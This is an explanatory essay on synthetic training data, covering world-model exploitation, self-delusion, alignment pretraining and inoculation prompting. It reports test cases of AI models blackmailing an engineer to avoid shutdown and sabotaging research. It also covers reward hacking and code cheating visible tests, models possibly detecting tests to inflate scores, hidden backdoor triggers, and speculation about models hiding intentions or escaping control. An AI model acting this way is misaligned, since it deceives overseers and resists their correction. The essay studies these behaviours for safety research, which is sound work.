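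Training data for acting should also include mistakes and their consequences. A world model that learned only from the actions of GPT-4o, a fairly capable agent, often failed to predict what happened when weaker agents did something odd. Like the chess engine that never gives away its queen, GPT-4o makes too few of these mistakes for the model to learn from. On the science tasks, the ratio for the smaller GPT-4o mini rose from 0.49 to 0.81 when the same number of training trajectories came from four different agents. These figures are rough because GPT-4o mini seldom succeeded in any version.

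### How policies exploit a simulator's errors

A simulator that is accurate on average can still badly mislead an agent, because the agent looks for the plan with the highest estimated value. Suppose 100 plans are all worth zero, and the simulator's estimate of each has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 1. The average estimate is about right, but an agent that picks the plan with the highest estimate will expect a value of about 2.5 and get zero. With 1,000 plans it will expect about 3.2, because searching more plans tends to turn up larger errors.

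Bengio and colleagues call such plans "false treasures" and propose averaging over several theories of the world as a defence. Averaging four simulators with independent errors halves the typical error, so the best of 100 plans would appear to be worth about 1.25. But simulators that learned from the same data tend to share errors, which averaging does not remove.

The online shop may be an example. Agents could use the world model to predict whether a purchase would succeed before making it, and keep shopping if it predicted failure. With up to two checks, GPT-4 Turbo's success rate rose from 17.7% to 33.3%, but with up to 50 it was only 25.6%. Li, Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to repeated checks pushing the agent into situations unlike those in the training data. More checks also make the agent more likely to stop at a purchase that the world model wrongly predicts will succeed.

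Simulated users can have exploitable faults too. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), describes a user model trained on 384,000 real conversations. When this model replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user, agents succeeded much less often, because GPT-4o had been too cooperative. An agent trained with GPT-4o as the user could learn to rely on help that real users don't give.

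According to the survey, developers limit such problems by connecting the simulator to a real database or by writing it as a program, so that its replies have to stay consistent. Realism alone is a poor measure of a simulator's usefulness. A predicted shop page can match the real one almost word for word and still leave out the product the agent needs. In one project, agents learned office tasks better in a simulated environment than in the real one, perhaps because the simulated replies were more consistent.

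### Robot data without robots

Some knowledge useful for acting may not depend on the details of any particular world. In *Learning Robot Behavior Priors from Non-Robotic Synthetic Data*, Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Amir and colleagues (2026) trained a small TabPFN-style network on abstract control problems with no robots, sensors or physical objects. One generator produced random multi-step decision problems, another produced single choices with hidden rewards, and a third produced systems whose state changes smoothly under each action.

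They then gave the network about 1,000 recorded moments from a real machine, with the actions taken, and had it predict the actions at other moments. The machines were a car, a robot arm, a pair of drones and a four-legged robot. The network predicted the right one of 64 possible actions 16.6% of the time, compared with 1.6% for random guessing and 3.9% for a network trained on TabPFN's ordinary tables. Training on the smoothly changing systems alone worked about as well on the real machines as training on data from all three generators. This suggests that the network mainly learned continuity over time, not how to plan.

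A network of the same size trained on robot recordings did far better on the datasets it had trained on but fell to chance on the others. In a simulated environment with several robots, training on three of the tasks gave 83% accuracy on those tasks and 27% on new ones, while the abstract training gave 55% and 61%. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues caution that a larger network might transfer better between robots. On some datasets, a network trained from scratch on 1,000 to 5,000 real examples from the target machine also overtook one that had started with the abstract problems.

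The network was tested on prediction and never controlled a robot. Half of its predictions used data from later in the recording, which a robot would not have when acting. A controller also has to cope with the results of its own errors, which never appear in a recording.

### A model's own output is an action

An agent can also draw wrong conclusions from its own behaviour. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trains on records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not how the expert knew. The model predicts the expert well, giving each box a 50% chance of being opened and, once the expert has opened box 1, correctly expecting the prize to be there.

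Now the model has to choose for itself. It picks box 1 at random, and if it treats this choice as it treated the expert's, it becomes certain that box 1 contains the prize. The real chance is still 50%. The expert's choice was evidence because it depended on where the prize was, and the model's choice did not. Ortega and colleagues call the mistake self-delusion. Let $w$ be where the prize is, $c$ the choice and $r$ what the box turns out to contain. After watching the expert, the model should update by

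$$P(w\mid c,r)\;\propto\;P(w)\,P(c\mid w)\,P(r\mid w,c)$$

After choosing for itself, it should use

$$P(w\mid do(c),r)\;\propto\;P(w)\,P(r\mid w,c)$$

The notation $do(c)$ marks an action that the model itself set. The second formula leaves out $P(c\mid w)$, the evidence from an informed person's choice, but keeps the evidence from the result, so finding a frog in box 1 implies that the prize is in box 2.

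Language models can also treat their own output as evidence. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that has no menu, generates a statement that cheeseburgers are on it, and then treats that statement as evidence that they are. People who state what is on a menu have usually seen it, so a model trained on their sentences continues from its own statement as if it came from someone who had seen the menu. This adds to the harm from copying answers the model had no basis for, because the model then bases further answers on them.

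The problem disappears when the model's input includes everything that the expert's choice depended on. In chess, the whole position is on the board, so a model that copies an engine's moves has no hidden information to infer from them. But a doctor may prescribe an antibiotic after noticing signs of infection that nobody wrote down in the medical records. A model trained on those records could choose the antibiotic itself and then, because of that choice, assign a higher probability to the patient having an infection.

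Ortega and colleagues show that expert correction during training can keep a model from treating its own actions as evidence. A model that only watches the expert act learns to treat actions as evidence. If the model instead acts and the expert then supplies the correct action, the model learns that its own earlier choices are not evidence.

Generated trajectories that go back into a training set therefore need a label showing who acted. Suppose a dataset contains a million boxes opened by the expert and a million opened at random by the model. A learner that can't tell them apart will expect the prize 75% of the time. With the label, it can learn that the expert finds the prize 100% of the time and the model 50%.

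## Generated text written to shape a model's conduct

Developers can also generate text to influence how a model behaves. People have written a great deal about honest advisers and scheming robots, and a language model learns from its training text what each would probably do next. Several researchers have proposed writing some or all of a model's training text so that the model comes to expect good conduct from an AI assistant and behaves that way when it plays one.

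### Two proposals from 2024

Beren Millidge argued in 2024 that generated data would let developers choose everything a model is trained on. They could inspect the whole pipeline because they would design it themselves. They would spend computation to get better text from the generator than it writes by default. The data would show the desired values in many kinds of situations and leave out dangerous knowledge and bad conduct. Developers would then test how the model applied these values in unfamiliar situations and revise the data where it failed.

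Millidge also suggested setting traps. The training data could describe a world slightly different from the real one, for example by giving certain software security holes that don't exist. A model that tried to escape human control would probably try to exploit these holes, and the failed attempt would expose it.

Millidge claims that nobody could talk such a model into bad behaviour, because it would have learned none. But language models can pick up new behaviour from a prompt, so leaving bad examples out of the training data makes this harder but not impossible.

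Roger Dearnaley's essay *A “Bitter Lesson” Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI* (2024) starts from a similar idea but argues that a model that had only read about people devoted to the good of all humanity would not understand real people, and might react badly when it met them. Dearnaley would therefore portray both humans as they are and AI systems that always act for humanity's collective well-being. Tags would mark every passage in which an AI speaks, thinks or acts. Whenever a human in the text did something selfish and harmful, an AI narrator would explain what was wrong with it.

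When people use the model, the software would begin each answer with the AI tag and end the answer if the model generated the closing tag. The model could then use what it learned about human deceit, but could not write as a deceitful human, except when quoting one inside another tag.

Dearnaley estimates that a model of roughly human ability would need about a quadrillion tokens of such text, the equivalent of ten billion books. At $10,000 a book, human authors would cost $100 trillion. Language models could do the work for about $40 billion at 2024 prices, including several rounds of grading, editing and cross-checking. People might still write 0.01% of the text.

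### Who supplies the information

A generator can write a million stories about honest AI systems, but writing them does not tell it what its developers mean by honesty. Let $X$ be the conduct the developers want, $C$ their specification, including any corrections they make, and $G$ the generator. The documents $S$ depend only on $C$, $G$ and chance, so the data processing inequality gives

$$I(X;S) \le I(X;C) + I(X;G\mid C)$$

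The first term comes from the people who specify good conduct. The second is what the generator has already learned about good conduct, mostly from human writing and from earlier training by people. A specification can be short because the generator was trained on so much text that shows what words like "fair" usually mean.

The generator also does a lot of computation that adds nothing to this total. A rule against misleading people fits on one line, but applying it to a copyright dispute or a falsified safety record takes some thought. Thousands of worked cases state consequences that a learner might not draw from the rule alone, much as EntiGraph's text stated connections between facts in a book.

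### Stories about good and bad AI systems

The main experiment on this idea is in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which compared four language models. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens of ordinary text. The last 50 billion tokens were used in midtraining, a late stage with longer and better documents.

Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, read articles and textbook chapters about AI safety and wrote 4,174 questions to measure conduct. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding a shutdown or gaining resources. In one question, an AI has to design its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals.

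For 2,671 of the questions, other models then wrote nearly 15 million documents, including news reports, research papers and science fiction. Half of the documents described an AI that chose the good action in a similar situation, and the other half described one that chose the bad action. Recording which of two actions is good takes at most 1 bit, so the answers to all these questions contain at most 2,671 bits. The documents total about 11 billion tokens, and almost all of their content comes from the questions, the safety texts behind the questions, and the generators' knowledge.

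The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any training as an assistant.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added, AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added, AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI, which meant replacing about 9% of the training text. Adding bad examples did comparatively little harm, and no harm on the questions that had no matching documents.

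Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training as assistants, including about 176,000 safety examples. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI also chose it less often than the ordinary model, perhaps because later training can more easily correct behaviour that a model represents clearly.

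The documents also worked when they were added late. The misalignment rate after assistant training was 13.2% when documents were included throughout, and 15.2% when a tenth as many were included only at the end. The side effects were modest, with average scores on seven tests of ability falling from 49% to between 45% and 47%. Each model was trained only once, so some of that drop could be chance.

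One objection is that the test questions resembled the documents. The 1,503 questions without matching documents only partly address this, because the same model wrote both sets of questions, in the same two-choice format and about the same kinds of danger. A model could do well on all of them by learning that AI characters choose the cooperative option in stories about AI safety. Choosing between two written options is also weak evidence of how a model behaves when it has tools and a long task.

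OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested this with a more capable model, about the size of the company's o4-mini. One copy trained on 340 million tokens of the documents about good AI, another on the same amount about bad AI, and a third on neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on maths, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller, especially on the textbook questions. In more realistic conversations, the copy trained on good examples and the one trained on bad examples behaved about equally well, and both did as well as or better than the third copy. On tasks where the model acted by itself, the three did not differ significantly on average.

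This seriously weakens the claim that such stories make a model better behaved in general. OpenAI suggests that training on any text about alignment, however the AI in it behaves, may make the subject more salient to a model. It may also make the model better at detecting tests, which would raise its scores without improving its conduct elsewhere. However, the experiment covered only one kind of document and one dataset size.

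### Documents about a model's principles

Anthropic had better results with documents that explain a model's principles. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) began with tests in which Claude 4 models, managing a fictional company's emails, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Claude's safety training at the time consisted almost entirely of chats. The researchers concluded that outside chats, the model acted as its original training text suggested an AI in a dramatic story would. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when a test gave the AI a name other than Claude.

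Kutasov and colleagues therefore generated documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic describes the character and values it wants Claude to have, along with stories about AI systems that live up to it. Training on a large set of these documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not target blackmail. In one comparison, adding about 12,000 stories reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3 relative to training on the other documents alone. Many of these stories showed an AI handling a difficult conversation and narrated its thoughts and feelings. The researchers don't know whether that narration matters or whether any stories about kind AI systems would be enough.

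The model learned the facts about its constitution less well when the researchers turned the documents into questions and answers. They suspect that a model learns facts mainly from documents, and that training it on answers that contain new facts may also teach it to make things up, as John Schulman had warned.

A second set of experiments compared good actions with good reasons, using Claude Sonnet 4 and three tests that tempted it to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

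| Additional training examples | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Claude resists similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| More examples with reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Claude advises users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

The advice in the last row is least like the tests, because the user faces the dilemma and Claude takes no action. To produce it, the researchers split the constitution into sections and had Claude write a difficult problem for each, revise it and draft an answer. Claude then rewrote the answer with the relevant section in view. Without this rewrite, the rate of misaligned actions was 19%. This suggests that the constitution added a great deal that Claude did not supply by default, although a second draft might have improved the answers even without it.

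The benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect the documents to prevent reward hacking where the training tasks reward it, and they can't rule out harmful behaviour that their tests miss.

It is hard to say why Anthropic succeeded where OpenAI did not. Anthropic's text explained principles and gave reasons, while OpenAI's described choices in fictional cases. Anthropic also did safety training afterward, which OpenAI deliberately left out. Nobody has tried both kinds of text on the same model with the same later training.

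### Removing bad examples or labelling them

Developers also have to decide what to do with the bad conduct already in their data. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak et al., 2023) compared several approaches. One was to remove the bad text. Another, called conditional training, was to keep it, put a tag in front of each passage marking it as good or bad, and then use the model only with the "good" tag. According to *Claude is Now Alignment Pretrained*, a 2026 post by Dearnaley, labelling worked better than removal. Korbak and colleagues also tried introducing the labels late in training, and Dearnaley describes the benefit as growing roughly with the logarithm of the amount of labelled data.

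This is slightly surprising, because in theory the two methods aim at the same output. By Bayes' rule, a model that has learned the labelled data perfectly writes a text $y$ after the good tag with probability

$$p(y\mid \text{good}) = \frac{p(y)\,p(\text{good}\mid y)}{p(\text{good})}$$

If the labels are always right, $p(\text{good}\mid y)$ is 1 for good text and 0 for bad text, and the result is exactly the distribution left after removing the bad text. So the advantage must come from what a real model learns by reading the bad text. For example, it can learn to recognise abuse in a user's message, which a model that has never seen abuse may fail to do.

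Tice and colleagues' results fit this. The well-behaved characters in their documents often consider the bad action and reject it, so the documents describe misconduct and make clear that it is wrong. In a LessWrong discussion of *Alignment Pretraining*, one of the researchers advised against removing discussion of AI from training data. A model trained without it would know less about AI risks and be less useful for safety research and advising policymakers.

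*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* tested a more elaborate kind of label, similar to the narrator in Dearnaley's proposal. The experimenters added generated moral reflections to 10% of the documents in a 100-billion-token training set. Across five sets of adversarial prompts, attacks on the resulting 1.7-billion-parameter model succeeded 1.7% of the time. This rate was 63% lower than that of a model trained on the same documents without reflections, which implies that the second model's rate was about 4.6%.

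### The same text under different instructions

An instruction in plain language can also act as a label. In October 2025, two groups described a method called inoculation prompting, in which developers ask the model for a bad behaviour during training and leave the request out afterwards.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model learned to do both everywhere. They then trained a new model on the same answers with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" in front of them. When tested without that instruction, the new model answered in English but still often used capitals. When the training instruction mentioned capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

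The surprisal of the answer explains most of this. Suppose a model chooses Spanish 1% of the time by default and 95% of the time when instructed to. The choice of Spanish then has a surprisal of 6.6 bits without the instruction and 0.07 bits with it. If a single weight controls the log-odds of Spanish, as in the coin model, training pushes that weight towards Spanish by 0.99 times the step size without the instruction and 0.05 times with it. The capital letters are equally surprising in both cases, so the model still learns them.

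An instruction should therefore work only if the model already associates it with the behaviour. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues tested this by first training a smaller model to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capitals when told "You are Alice". Afterwards, "You are Bob" worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect, and it is unclear why.

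The method also works on more worrying traits, such as the general malice a model can pick up from training on insecure code. Putting the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the training examples almost eliminated the malice, but the model still learned to write insecure code. An instruction that mentioned code but not its flaws made no difference. In another test, half the examples contained a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. An instruction that mentioned "an unusual token", without identifying it, made the trigger largely ineffective.

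Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tried the method on four kinds of flawed training data. They also measured how strongly each candidate instruction brought out the bad behaviour before training, and compared this with how well the instruction prevented the model from learning that behaviour.

| What the examples taught | Instruction during training | Correlation |
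|---|---|---|
| Code that passes only the visible test | Make the code work only on that test | 0.57 |
| Higher ratings for reviews that mention ambiance | Rate those reviews higher | 0.90 |
| Agreement with users' maths answers, which were always right | Treat the user's answer as correct | 0.57 |
| Persuasive but abusive replies on Reddit | Write a mean reply | 0.69 |

In all four cases, well-chosen instructions reduced the bad behaviour and mostly preserved the useful skill. With two of four instructions, a model trained entirely on code that cheated its tests solved more problems properly than it had before training.

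The method can be fragile. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well in the maths task, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. In early tests, the protection also seemed to weaken with longer training. Two of the six models became more willing to misbehave when asked, which is a problem if the public can write the prompts. Wichers and colleagues suggest adding examples of the model refusing such requests.

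*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found another weakness. Instructions often failed to bring out harmful behaviour, possibly because the models refused them. After trying ten versions, the experimenters got a stronger response by asking the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor". Both 2025 papers used only supervised fine-tuning, but Azarbal and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning in the same year. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues report that it could reduce reward hacking there too.

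Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic used the same principle in the other direction. To get examples with more ethical reasoning, they instructed Claude to be honest and respect rules while it wrote its answers, then deleted the instruction before training. The answers were more surprising without it, so the model learned to behave that way unprompted. They also put an instruction to be ruthless in front of well-behaved answers, which made the good conduct even more surprising and lowered the rate of misconduct further.

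### Errors in the specification

A commenter on Dearnaley's essay objected that most of the difficulty lies in "designing the thing that generates the synthetic data". Someone has to describe good conduct in enough detail to cover cases nobody has thought of, including new moral questions that a very capable AI has to work out. Dearnaley accepts that this is the hard part, but it becomes a problem of ethics, policy, writing and editing, and many people who are not engineers can help with those. Anthropic's experience gives this some support, but it involved blackmail and sabotage, which nearly everyone agrees are wrong, and a specification will be much harder to write where people disagree.

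Another commenter pointed out that people make systematic mistakes, and that a generator would repeat them throughout the data. Dearnaley had hoped that several models could check one another. If three models each act on the wrong motives 1% of the time, and they fail independently, at least two fail at once only 0.03% of the time. But if the training text is wrong about a type of case that comes up 0.5% of the time, all three models would fail on those cases, and no vote could bring the failure rate below 0.5%. Dearnaley added correlated errors to the essay's list of problems.

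Dearnaley replied that the same weakness affects training on human feedback, and that the first model only has to be good enough to want to improve and to help find the flaws in its own training data. The commenter answered that a model trained on certain mistakes is especially bad at finding them. A small case at Anthropic illustrates the worry. When researchers selected Claude's answers with the model that normally scores them for reinforcement learning, the results were even worse than the 15% in the table. They think that model had the same poor judgement in these situations as Claude.

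### Text that looks fabricated

A different danger is that a capable model might recognise the text as artificial and react badly. *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, a LessWrong post from June 2026, argues that generated stories and articles stand out because nothing else in the training data refers to them. It cites Krasheninnikov and colleagues, who found that models can learn how reliable a document is and use its contents differently as a result.

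The model might then identify with another familiar story, in which parents raise their children on a false picture of the world and the children discover the truth and rebel. A model that took on the children's role might distrust its developers and hide its intentions from them. The post's author calls the argument speculative and prefers honest training data, such as Claude's constitution, which tries to change Claude's principles without changing its beliefs about the world.

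One reply suggested telling the model which documents are synthetic and what they are for. This should do little to weaken the training, because Slocum and colleagues found in 2025 that the stated reliability of a source hardly affected how well such training worked. The author agreed that developers should do this, but noted that Slocum and colleagues also found implanted beliefs to be brittle when they contradict basic knowledge. Their study also used about 20 million tokens, compared with 11 billion in the alignment pretraining dataset.

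In another reply, a commenter doubts that a model could notice the problem in time. It would have to recognise the documents while still learning from them, or recall them in detail later. By then it would have seen synthetic text written for many purposes and would have no particular reason to resent this kind. The author answers that worked maths solutions do not misrepresent the world, whereas invented reports about AI might.

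No experiment has tested whether such distrust develops. If it does, invented news articles and research papers like those in Tice and colleagues' dataset seem more likely to cause it than Anthropic's stories, which are clearly fictional.

### Conduct in new situations

In a discussion of *Pretraining on Aligned AI Data Dramatically Reduces Misalignment*, another 2026 post by Dearnaley, a reader observed that a well-behaved AI character could secretly be waiting for a better chance to misbehave. If a sincere AI and a scheming one would act identically in a story, by Bayes' rule the story provides no evidence about which one it portrays. Dearnaley replied that much of the generated text was factual in style. To read that text as describing a scheming AI, one would have to assume that every safety measure had missed the scheme, which is possible but less likely.

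Text that describes a character's thoughts provides more evidence about the character than text that describes only its actions, because a schemer might act the same way but would think differently. This may partly explain why examples with ethical reasoning worked better for Anthropic than examples of good actions alone.

A commenter on *Claude is Now Alignment Pretrained* raised the broader concern that training may instil something that only coincides with good values in the situations tested, and that testing a model with few options cannot show what a much more powerful one would do. Some evidence already shows that tests close to the training data can mislead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on situations like those in the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained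 with the broader methods.

More varied training text can therefore improve conduct in new situations, at least in models of similar ability, but it does not reliably protect a model against later training on bad data. Tice and colleagues tested whether their documents would stop a model from becoming broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful examples, and found no benefit.
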